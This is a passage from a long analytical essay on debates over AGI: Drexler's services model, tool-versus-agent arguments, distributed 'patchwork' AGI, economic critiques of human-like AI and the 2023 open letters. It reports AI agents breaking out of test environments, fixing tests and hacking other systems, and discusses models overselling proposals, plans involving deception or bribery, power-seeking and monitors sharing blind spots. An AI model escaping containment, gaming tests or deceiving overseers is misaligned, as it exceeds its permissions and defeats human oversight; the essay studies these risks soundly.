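5. The managers choose among a few finished designs that trade cost against speed and risk.
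6. Execution programs order the steel, schedule the contractors and run the machinery, each with a fixed budget and an end date.
7. Monitoring programs record how the factory performs, and developers use the records to improve the next design program.

The managers could instead give one agent the whole job of building a battery factory and keeping it profitable. That agent would have reasons to gather more money and influence than the building work requires, and to stay switched on, since a factory can start losing money at any time. It would also check its own plans.

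Separate services reduce those problems. Continuing to exist after delivering the layouts doesn't help the design program do its task, and optimising it harder for that task leaves less room for anything else. Drexler writes that such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The company can test each program separately and replace one that fails. It can also inspect what passes between the programs, even if nobody understands how they work inside.

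The design program might still oversell the layout it proposes, but Drexler thinks this depends on how developers score the program. Say a layout is worth $10 million to the company if the managers accept it and nothing if they don't. An honest description has a 50% chance of acceptance and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. If the score is the expected result, the honest description gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the exaggerated one gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, so training favours exaggeration. If the score is the expected result *given that the managers accept*, both descriptions get 10, so training doesn't favour exaggeration. However, Drexler admits that companies can choose among rival advisers and may choose the one whose proposals sound best.

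### What can still go wrong

Some dangers are no smaller when AI takes the form of services rather than a single agent. A client could ask the same services for a nerve gas factory, or for an app that is as addictive as possible. The services would also give people better tools for building the kind of self-improving agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. Drexler expected ordinary harms such as accidents, crime and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people thought, because automated research would speed up progress.

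A less obvious problem is that a bounded program can produce a plan that sets no limits on how its goal is reached. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, imagined asking a service to plan a cure for cancer. The service would run for a limited time and then stop, with no aim of preserving itself. Its plan could still involve deceiving people, or killing everyone, if that served the goal as stated. Shah answered that the dangerous intermediate goals would now be "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. Shah thought this seemed easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why.

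In the factory, such a plan might include bribing the building inspector. The checking programs and the managers would have to catch it. The services model allows this checking but doesn't require it, and Dai worried that somebody in a hurry would skip the human review and send plans straight to the machines that carry them out.

The model also has its own danger, because services may interact in ways their developers didn't intend. Customers and developers copy the services that do well, whatever the reason for their success. A market of services could therefore drift towards accumulating money and influence even though no program in it has that goal. Drexler calls this kind of drift a "tropism", the word for a plant's growth towards light. He concedes that there is no clear boundary between agents and systems that merely behave like them, and that people who deliberately build money-maximising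 agents would pose an especially hard problem.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls AGI an illusion. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, identifies three fallacies in the idea: that a machine's intelligence could be general without limit, that machines have human-like motives, and that superior calculation is enough to give a machine power. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the paper, treats these fallacies as central to predictions that AGI will cause human extinction. They are real mistakes, but Carlsmith's version of the safety argument doesn't straightforwardly depend on them.

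AI can be dangerous without unlimited generality. Drexler argues that limits on time, information and computing power rule out a system that is competent at everything, but he still expects services to cover any task people want done. A collection of programs that could design weapons, break into computers and run influence campaigns would be dangerous even if it couldn't do many other tasks.

The charge of anthropomorphism also doesn't apply to the usual argument as stated. Instrumental convergence concerns what would help an agent reach its goal, and the orthogonality thesis allows that goal to be entirely inhuman. Drexler's version of the charge is better. Theorists developed the rational agent as an idealised human decision-maker. Even without human values and weaknesses, it still resembles a person in having its own aims for the world and a continuous existence in which to pursue them.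 Advanced AI might have neither. Drexler can therefore accept the safety argument for agents of that kind and still ask why anyone should expect AI to take that form.

*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later review of his own report, notes that language models learn to imitate all sorts of people, and that the right prompt can get one to play an AI bent on world conquest. A model can play this role whether or not conquest would be rational for it. Calling it a fallacy to expect human-like motives is less reassuring when developers trained the system on human writing. The model may only be acting the part, but if it has access to a bank account while doing so, the harm to the account holder may be the same.

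Mueller's point about calculation is the most useful of the three. Even a perfect factory design makes no batteries until someone buys steel, and a plan for seizing power also needs money, machines or people to carry it out. Carlsmith's argument takes this into account, unlike stories in which a machine in a sealed room takes over the world by thinking alone. Its first step includes persuasion and engineering, and in its second step people deploy the systems, which usually means connecting them to the outside world. The power a clever system gets therefore depends largely on how much access people give it.

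### Why tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, an early critic of the standard picture, proposed that powerful AI could remain a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and leaves the driver free to ignore them. Gwern Branwen quotes this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that agents will outcompete tools.

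Part of the argument is economic. People who check each step become the slowest part of the process. Suppose people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the software doing the rest becomes $s$ times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain for the whole job:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/h$. If the factory's managers take up 10 days of a 20-day design cycle, even infinitely fast software only doubles the pace. With software ten times faster, the cycle takes 11 days, and the managers still take up 10 of them. Removing them would then make the cycle eleven times faster, so the temptation to remove them grows as the software improves.

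Human checking can also lose its value. For some years, chess players who chose among a computer's suggestions did better than the computer alone. According to Gwern, from around 2007 wins in such games increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

Drexler answers the point about speed by distinguishing tactics from strategy. He expects people to hand over missile defence and high-speed trading to machines, because fractions of a second count there. Strategy is slower, and people can decide in advance how machines should respond. For example, the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for very fast retaliation. A system that can make excellent decisions could also give its owners excellent options to choose from.

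That works as long as the owners' choices add something. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive, even if there is plenty of time to decide. The pressure Gwern describes can therefore extend to strategy when AIs make better decisions, even if speed doesn't matter.

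Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more than one that can't. A short proof supports this. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, provided it has enough training to learn when acting doesn't help.

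But Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a network focusing on one part of a picture and a program selecting its own training examples. Neither needs a goal in the outside world. The argument shows that developers gain by giving systems choices. To support the standard safety argument, it would also have to show that they gain by giving systems open-ended goals, and the economic half of the essay gives more support for that claim.

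### When services add up to one agent

Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most mental work well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that weaker services, though easier to make safe, are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Some work is hard to divide among separate services. While writing the comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo kept an overall impression of them in mind and revised it along the way, and couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, deep learning systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems that people had divided into stages. Shah expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but expected unified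 agents to outperform them at most tasks once developers could build such agents.

Even when the work can be divided among services, some program has to coordinate them. In the factory, it would decide when to call on the designer, which checker's result to accept and what to do if the steel is late. A program that could manage any project would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow a plan for months. Those are features of the agent that Drexler wanted to do without. If its owners told this overseer to maximise shareholder value, it would use the other services to do so. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Drexler could break the overseer into services too, but it is unclear how much performance the company would lose if no part of the system tracked the whole job.

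Language models proved Drexler partly wrong. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In a later review, he accepts that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that broad ability in one system "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his claim that unified agents are needlessly complex.

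The same models support some of his other points. They learned a great deal from text, with little or no acting in the world. A general model can also fill a narrow role, so the factory's designer and its fire-safety checker could be the same model with different instructions and further training. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable than teams of task-focused ones, and he thought bragging rights were a poor reason to take the risk.

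### AGI spread across many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, share Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services but find it much less reassuring. All five work at Google DeepMind, which still officially aims to build AGI. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" holds that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

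In their example, agent A takes a request for a financial report and sends agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. Shared communication standards let agents find and use one another's skills. By late 2026 a strong model could do all four jobs itself, so the reason to divide the work is now more cost than missing skills. Cost is still a good reason, because few businesses want to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper one will do.

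A company that builds an AGI can test it before release, but nobody releases a patchwork of agents as a whole. The patchwork might develop gradually as agents acquire skills and contacts, or suddenly when someone introduces a program that is better at dividing up work. It might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical tasks, while setting the objectives itself. Tests of individual models would miss these developments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, takes up the hypothesis and also concludes that verifying each agent doesn't make the whole system safe.

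Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of their members. This is compatible with Drexler's view, since he denied only that a group *must* act as one agent. Whether it does depends largely on whether anything rewards the group as a whole. The programs for the two rival shops have separate scores, so they compete. If one owner bought both shops and scored the programs on joint profits, they could score higher by no longer undercutting each other, and customers would face something much more like a single agent.

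The DeepMind researchers propose keeping agents in controlled markets with restricted links to the internet and real finance. They would add monitoring, regulation and safety requirements for each agent as further layers of protection. They expect every layer to fail sometimes and rely on the layers failing in different cases. If each of the four layers independently missed one dangerous plan in ten, one in 10,000 would get past them all, but if they all missed the same plans, one in ten would get through.

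Independence may be hard to get, because agents may be copies of one underlying model and copies share blind spots. The paper notes that agents may be copies, but counts this as an advantage because copies should coordinate well. In Drexler's factory too, a checker built from the same model as the designer may miss the same faults.

### What companies had built by late 2026

By late 2026, companies were running general models as agents, both alone and in large teams. The models support Shah and Ngo's view, because one model can do work that Drexler had expected to be divided among specialists. The teams are closer to what Drexler described. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration, or coordinating those components, has become central. However, an orchestrator with a broad enough job is the kind of overseer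 Ngo described, so the spread of such systems doesn't count against the worry about agents.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the danger of superintelligence, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce initiative whether or not developers asked for it. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The amount of work AIs can do unsupervised has also grown quickly. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues put the limit for most models at under three hours on software tasks. Astra's figure in September 2026 was about 12 hours, at a 50% success rate.

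Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed more serious cases, in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases count against Drexler's expectation that a bounded task will keep behaviour within bounds, since a test is about as bounded as a task can be. They also weaken Mueller's point about calculation and power, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. They are much weaker evidence for an agent with long-term ambitions, since breaking out may have been just a useful step towards finishing the task. Drexler's expectation depended on developers penalising a system for side effects as well as rewarding it for results, and the escapes suggest that developers hadn't managed this.

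Drexler also hoped that people could supervise opaque programs by controlling and monitoring their inputs and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute finds newer models harder to monitor, which supports sceptics of oversight. Someone watching the factory's design program from outside sees only the requirements it receives and the layouts it produces, and may miss a subtle but dangerous flaw in a layout. But this difficulty is no reason to put everything inside a single agent, which would leave even fewer places to monitor.

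## "How AI Fails Us": the 2021 case against imitating humans

Drexler thought nobody needed to build a human-like agent. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021) argues that trying to build one does harm even if the attempt fails. Harvard University published the paper in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Its seven authors include the political theorist Danielle Allen, the AI scholar Kate Crawford, the leading machine learning researcher Michael Jordan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize. Some of the seven worked for Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI.

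"How AI Fails Us" criticises "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the richest labs fund and build it, together with the future those labs say they are working towards. The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", a label for socialism as governments practised it, as opposed to the ideal. Siddarth and colleagues start from OpenAI's mission, DeepMind's plan to "solve intelligence" and Yann LeCun's goal at Facebook of "human-level AI", and find the same commitments behind all three. The labs measure progress by competition with humans, and they want machines that work without human input or oversight. The result is centralisation, in which a small group of engineers directs a great deal of money and makes decisions that affect everyone else.

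"How AI Fails Us" avoids attacking AGI directly for two reasons. The term describes an end state and leaves out the money, data and labour that go into AI now. Many of its authors also thought AGI too poorly defined to oppose, and worried that arguing against it would make it look like a meaningful goal. This was a sensible choice, since a company can do damage while chasing something it can't define, and the argument doesn't depend on settling whether AGI has arrived. But the broader target also includes Facebook's ranking of posts and 1990s industrial robots, which nobody built to be generally intelligent. Much of the paper's evidence of harm comes from these older systems.

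### The cost of being almost as good as a person

Suppose a person does a task for $20. A machine that does it for $19 saves the employer $1, and one that does it for $2 saves $18. Either machine displaces the worker, who is $5 worse off if the best other job they can find pays $15 for the same time. Together, the employer and the worker are therefore $4 poorer with the first machine and $13 richer with the second. The employer has reason to buy either one, because the worker bears the $5 loss.

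The example depends on the worker being unable to find another job worth $20. In a perfect labour market that job would exist, and even the $19 machine would be a small gain for society. Siddarth and colleagues reply that real labour markets have several well-known faults, including employers with the power to hold down wages and taxes that fall more heavily on labour than on machines. If a payroll tax adds $2 to the cost of the $20 worker, the employer will buy even a $21 machine.

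"How AI Fails Us" compares the problem to the "uncanny valley" in animation, where viewers like characters more as they become more lifelike, until the characters are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. Improving a machine that is far worse than people at a task does no harm, because the machine threatens nobody's job. Improving one that is far better than people is also harmless, because it has already taken the job. But when a machine is close to human performance, a small improvement puts people out of work for little gain, so a field that aims for human parity is aiming for the range where improvement does the most harm.

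Cheap automation can also create work, because customers buy more when prices fall. For example, a $40 repair might pay $20 to the person who finds the fault and $20 to the person who fixes it. If a machine takes over finding the fault and competition forces the firm to pass on the savings, total wages will recover only if customers buy twice as many repairs. That is very unlikely if the price falls to $39, but possible if it falls to $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the lost work the displacement effect and the extra demand the productivity effect. They conclude that workers have less to fear from "brilliant" machines than from "so-so technologies" such as automated customer service, which replaces people without doing the job much better.

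New technology can also create new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Using data on American industries, they estimate that displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Siddarth and colleagues rely on this research for their claim that technology has tilted too far towards automation.

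The estimates are indirect, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from the share of each industry's income that went to workers, rather than counting the tasks that machines took over. They removed the changes in that share that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then attributed what was left to automation if it was negative and to new tasks if it was positive. This assumes competitive markets, so if a firm became a monopoly and raised its prices, the method could count the resulting fall in workers' share as automation. Siddarth and colleagues name growing market power as one cause of that fall. They also admit that the automation of this period mostly didn't use the tools now called AI.

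The best reply to the argument about competition is that machines that only match workers can lead to much more useful ones. A developer who wants the $2 machine may have to build the $19 one first, and the worker loses the task only once. Siddarth and colleagues would prefer developers to go straight to systems that surpass people, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures better than people could and gave medical researchers something new to work with. That was possible because there was plenty of suitable data on proteins and a clear test of success. Language models instead learned to imitate human writing before they could do anything that people couldn't.

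### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) turns the argument about wages into one about power. He distinguishes automation, in which machines do what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do things they couldn't do before. A bulldozer augments its driver, who can move far more earth than someone with a shovel and earn more for it.

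People whose work is indispensable can demand a share of the profits and a say in decisions, but they lose that bargaining power if machines can replace them. A fully automated economy might be rich enough to support everyone, but most people would depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners and couldn't threaten to stop working if the owners stopped paying. The trap is that people without power have no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson compares it to free trade, whose supporters expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners gained enough power to avoid doing so.

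Knowledge is part of the same problem. No one person can know enough to run even a medium-sized company, so owners have always had to share some power with the people who know how things work. Employees also take their knowledge with them when they leave, but once that knowledge is in software, the company can own, copy and keep it.

Brynjolfsson writes about "human-like" rather than "human-level" AI because people aren't at the top of a single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees, for example, have better short-term memory. But a machine that does a job well and cheaply can take it from a worker, and weaken the worker's bargaining power, even if it thinks nothing like a human. The trap is therefore mostly about human-level performance, despite the name.

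To show the limits of automation, Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. Machines would herd the sheep, make the pots and chant over the sick. The Greeks would have had lives of leisure, but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods. About 60% of workers now have occupations that didn't exist in 1940. This is a good argument against automating today's tasks and stopping there, but it works less well against AGI, because a machine that could do all intellectual work could also invent new medicines, which Daedalus's machines could not.

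Three groups nevertheless have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine for a worker without reorganising the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than returns on capital. In the United States, the top federal rates in 2021 were 37% on wages and 20% on returns on capital. Brynjolfsson wants to correct these incentives without slowing the technology.

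It is often hard to say whether a technology helps people or replaces them. Brynjolfsson uses radiology to show how difficult it is to automate a whole job, since reading mammograms is only one of a radiologist's 27 tasks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer, a medical news site. The same software made radiologists better at their work and reduced the need for them. Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology, was also hard to classify. Siddarth and colleagues praised it as a step towards working with people, but five years later OpenAI's models could work on software for hours with nobody involved.

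Acemoglu has since moved from "augmentation" to "pro-worker AI", which *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, shares their wish for better technology and more equal incomes, but doubts that anyone can tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. The definition does suggest a test: whether employers will pay more for a skill after the new tool arrives. But the answer may come years after the developer has to decide what to build, and it can differ between workers. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work makes nurses' skills more valuable and may make doctors' skills less so.

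### Autonomy and Goodhart's law

Siddarth and colleagues think that the pursuit of autonomy rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. People with modern brains made very slow progress until they had institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. Psychologists have found that even individual reasoning develops through talking and arguing with others. If intelligence belongs largely to groups, then a machine meant to be intelligent by itself imitates human intelligence poorly.

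Acemoglu's later work extends this into a warning about AI's effect on the group. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* explains a model in which people benefit privately from information about their own situation, while everyone benefits from a shared stock of general knowledge. In the model, AI agents make the private information more valuable and weaken people's incentives to add to the shared stock. For example, a programmer who gets a private answer from an AI has less reason to post the question and solution publicly.

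That is a real concern, but the social nature of human intelligence doesn't show that machines need people. AI systems can also be social while leaving people out. Language models learned from a huge body of human writing, and companies now run them in teams that divide up tasks and check one another's work.

The stronger objection to autonomy is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose a social network wants to show its users posts they will value, and measures this by clicks. The most-clicked of ten posts is probably worth reading, but the most-clicked of ten million is more likely to be a false rumour or an insult. A powerful optimiser is therefore more likely than a weak one to find the rare posts that get many clicks but that users don't value.

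Siddarth and colleagues think it is a mistake to turn a complicated social question into a single number and then optimise it. They write that Facebook's pursuit of engagement has already helped fuel a genocide in Myanmar. They also argue that clicks don't measure profit well, because clicks correlate poorly with whether customers are satisfied or mean to come back. This is their answer to critics who would blame capitalism because Facebook wanted profits.

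An autonomous system with an ambitious goal is especially prone to going wrong, because it can consider a huge range of actions and nobody is there to interrupt it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the extreme case. Siddarth and colleagues therefore accuse the field of creating the problem it claims to solve. Its leaders call for powerful machines that don't need people, warn that such machines could be catastrophic, and then fund alignment research to prevent the catastrophe. A simpler solution would be to build limited systems that work inside human institutions, where people can object when something goes wrong.

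Most of this is already part of the case for AI safety. "How AI Fails Us" cites Drexler's services model and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. Siddarth and colleagues think Russell's idea is right and that it undermines the goal of autonomy. Their accusation is fair to a company that builds autonomous agents while studying how to control them, but unfair to a researcher who would rather nobody built them and expects that somebody will.

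The paper is also inconsistent about the orthogonality thesis. It rejects the thesis on the grounds that intelligence isn't a single general quality, but its warning about Goodhart's law relies on something close to that thesis, because it describes systems that are extremely good at pursuing a number regardless of what the number was supposed to measure. Intelligence that is social can also serve bad goals, as when a tobacco company uses the combined knowledge of thousands of people to sell cigarettes.

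Acemoglu moved closer to the safety researchers' view after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints his argument that the problem is "distorted intelligence" and not superintelligence. He argues that the agents followed metrics that couldn't fully specify what people wanted, and that they will malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans replies that an intelligence can be both super and distorted, and that this is the traditional concern of AI safety. That seems right, because a system's skill at pursuing the wrong target makes the distortion dangerous.

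Acemoglu proposes confining AI to safe domains and treating it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would put experimentation "in the hands of the few". This objection is awkward for Acemoglu because one of the main aims of *How AI Fails Us* was to keep decisions out of the hands of the few.

### The comparison with Soviet planning

According to Siddarth and colleagues, centralisation follows from the other two commitments. If a lab's success depends on what its machine can do alone, the lab should put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had about 150 employees, so this was almost $7 million per employee. According to the paper, that roughly equals Soviet investment in 1975 per employee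 of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

The figure is a poor measure of central planning, because an investment fund can also direct billions of dollars with a small staff. Gosplan was powerful because factories had to follow its orders, whereas OpenAI's customers could buy from someone else or buy nothing.

The comparison with central planning works better as a point about knowledge. Soviet planners couldn't see everything that happened in farms and factories, so local managers made many of the real decisions. Where the planners got their way, they pursued narrow targets and built things like giant cities where nobody wanted to live. Siddarth and colleagues think engineers make the same mistake when they try to design a neutral system from the centre and end up reproducing the biases in their data. They rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit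 all of humanity, and DeepMind's as "Solve central planning, and trust the central planners" to use it to solve everything else.

This argument and the Turing Trap predict different failures. Soviet planning failed because the central planners knew too little. If AI companies have the same problem, their systems should work badly, and less centralised competitors should beat them. Brynjolfsson worries that AI will let owners gather knowledge that used to be spread among their workers, in which case centralised control could work very well for the owners. A critic can fear both outcomes, but evidence that AI is succeeding counts against the first and makes the second more worrying.

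OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and with developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that many large American companies were already using open models, often Chinese ones, and asked why anyone should still worry about centralised power. Acemoglu said he went "back and forth" on this. He put the chance that competition will keep the makers of the main models from dominating at about 30%, a figure he admitted was made up. Against that, he pointed to the large investments in the leading companies, which make sense only if investors expect a few winners.

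Open models also show that a lab can build a general system without keeping control of it. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) blames the enormous cost of American AI on decisions that companies make under market pressure, since the technology doesn't require constant retraining at the largest possible scale. This suggests that centralisation results more from who pays for human-level machines than from the desire to build them. But open weights don't remove the problem, because people can choose how to use a model only after a small group has decided what to train it on and what to train it for.

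### Digital plurality

Siddarth and colleagues call for "digital plurality", a variety of technologies that complement people, build on one another, and let people help set goals. They do not name a single replacement for actually existing AI because they object to choosing one path for everybody.

Some of the paper's examples are older than the AI companies. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart started a project on "augmenting human intellect", partly because the early excitement about AI worried him. Six years later his team demonstrated windows and the computer mouse. J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted "man-computer symbiosis", funded the work that led to the internet. A more recent example is Taiwan, where activists built online platforms that help many people discuss a policy and look for agreement. According to the paper, more than half of the country's 24 million people have taken part.

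"How AI Fails Us" recommends that developers pay people whose data they use and give communities a say in models built from their data. It also recommends that researchers study how each major technology affected jobs after its introduction. Companies would report how their products affect the distribution of wealth and decision-making, as many already report their environmental impact.

The evidence for this programme is thin. Siddarth and colleagues say they can't measure its overall value because existing research doesn't try to measure the right things. That may be true, but it is a weak basis for redirecting billions of dollars. The examples show that computers can be very useful without imitating people, which few AI researchers would deny, but not that Wikipedia or a deliberation platform could replace a general model. The two approaches can also work together. eBird, which has over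 a billion bird records from volunteers, uses an app that runs on deep learning. "How AI Fails Us" accepts this, since it objects to the labs' goals and not to their techniques.

A harder problem is that calling human-like AI undesirable doesn't stop other people from building it. Siddarth and colleagues dismiss the race between China and the West as a false contest because both sides would end up with a technical elite in control. Even if they are right, a government that expects its rival to gain a military advantage from AI still has a reason to race. "How AI Fails Us" compares reforms that leave the main project in place to diversifying the aristocracy in pre-revolutionary France. Safety research is one such reform, but it can at least help if the project goes ahead anyway.

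The $20 task illustrates the same difficulty. The employer buys the $19 machine to save $1, and a more attractive vision of technology doesn't change that. Acemoglu told Conversations with Tyler that he doesn't want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He wants to start by changing the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. His own economics suggests giving policy the larger role. Taxing labour and machines equally would stop employers from buying the $21 machine, and subsidising wages might stop them from buying the $19 one. Such measures would have less influence on a lab that expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars.

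### The forecasts in 2026

"How AI Fails Us" predicted that the pursuit of human-level AI would displace workers, concentrate wealth and produce disappointing productivity gains. The first two predictions look more accurate than the third.

Companies are still trying to automate human work. MIT Sloan says much corporate use of AI aims to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people, and CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* (2026) describes teaching AI to do people's jobs as a booming industry. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The study behind the article found that the gap came from people who were never hired,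 and named AI as a possible cause. AI can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT was less than five months old when the decline began. But if employers preferred not to fire anyone, displacement would appear as fewer openings for new workers.

Wealth has become far more concentrated than in the paper's $1 billion example. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Associated Press called it the biggest offering ever, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading. That valuation is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap open models will soon compete away the profits, though it rests on investors' forecasts, which can be wrong.

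Acemoglu still doubts that AI will raise productivity much. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) by about 0.55% over a decade, with only about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. A month later, Acemoglu told Cowen that models had improved faster than he expected but useful applications had developed slowly, and that he would raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically". Cowen suggested that half a percentage point *a year* was easy to imagine, which over ten years would be about nine times the 0.55% estimate. Acemoglu wished that were true, but expected only one or two years of very rapid growth in the decade to 2034.

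"How AI Fails Us" underestimated general AI most clearly in mathematics. Its model of good AI was a specialised system such as AlphaFold, but in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's general model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, in the kind of collaboration that Siddarth and colleagues hoped for, but Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the proof quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Human guidance may stay valuable for longer in work where computers can't check the answer. Still, the proof is a major advance from a model that first learned by imitating people, which supports the view that developers can cross the uncanny valley instead of avoiding it.

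Acemoglu still thinks that imitation is the wrong goal. In *do we need to redirect AI* (2026), he argues that AGI would be the natural path only if machine intelligence were just like human intelligence, and that the two have different strengths. People can learn from a few examples and from one another, while machines can find patterns in huge amounts of data. That is a good reason to combine them, but it gets weaker whenever machines acquire another human strength. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that people were taken in by what OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others were offering "because we haven't articulated a reasonable alternative". Digital plurality was meant to be one, but five years later it had not drawn the main investors away from general models.

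## The 2023 open letters and the dispute over whose risks count

ChatGPT brought the dispute about AGI to a much larger audience. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Within days, four researchers whose work the letter cited replied that the signatories were worried about the wrong harms. In May, the heads of the leading labs signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk from AI with that of nuclear war.

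### Two letters and a reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins with the risks of "human-competitive intelligence" and mentions AGI only when citing a statement by OpenAI. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilisation. They wanted every lab to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

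Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the early signatories, and the letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Some early names were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had a stake in the matter, since he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

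The letter didn't explain how to measure a model's power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers it cited, made this objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a smaller model can be more capable. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether a lab was complying, and the labs continued training despite the letter.

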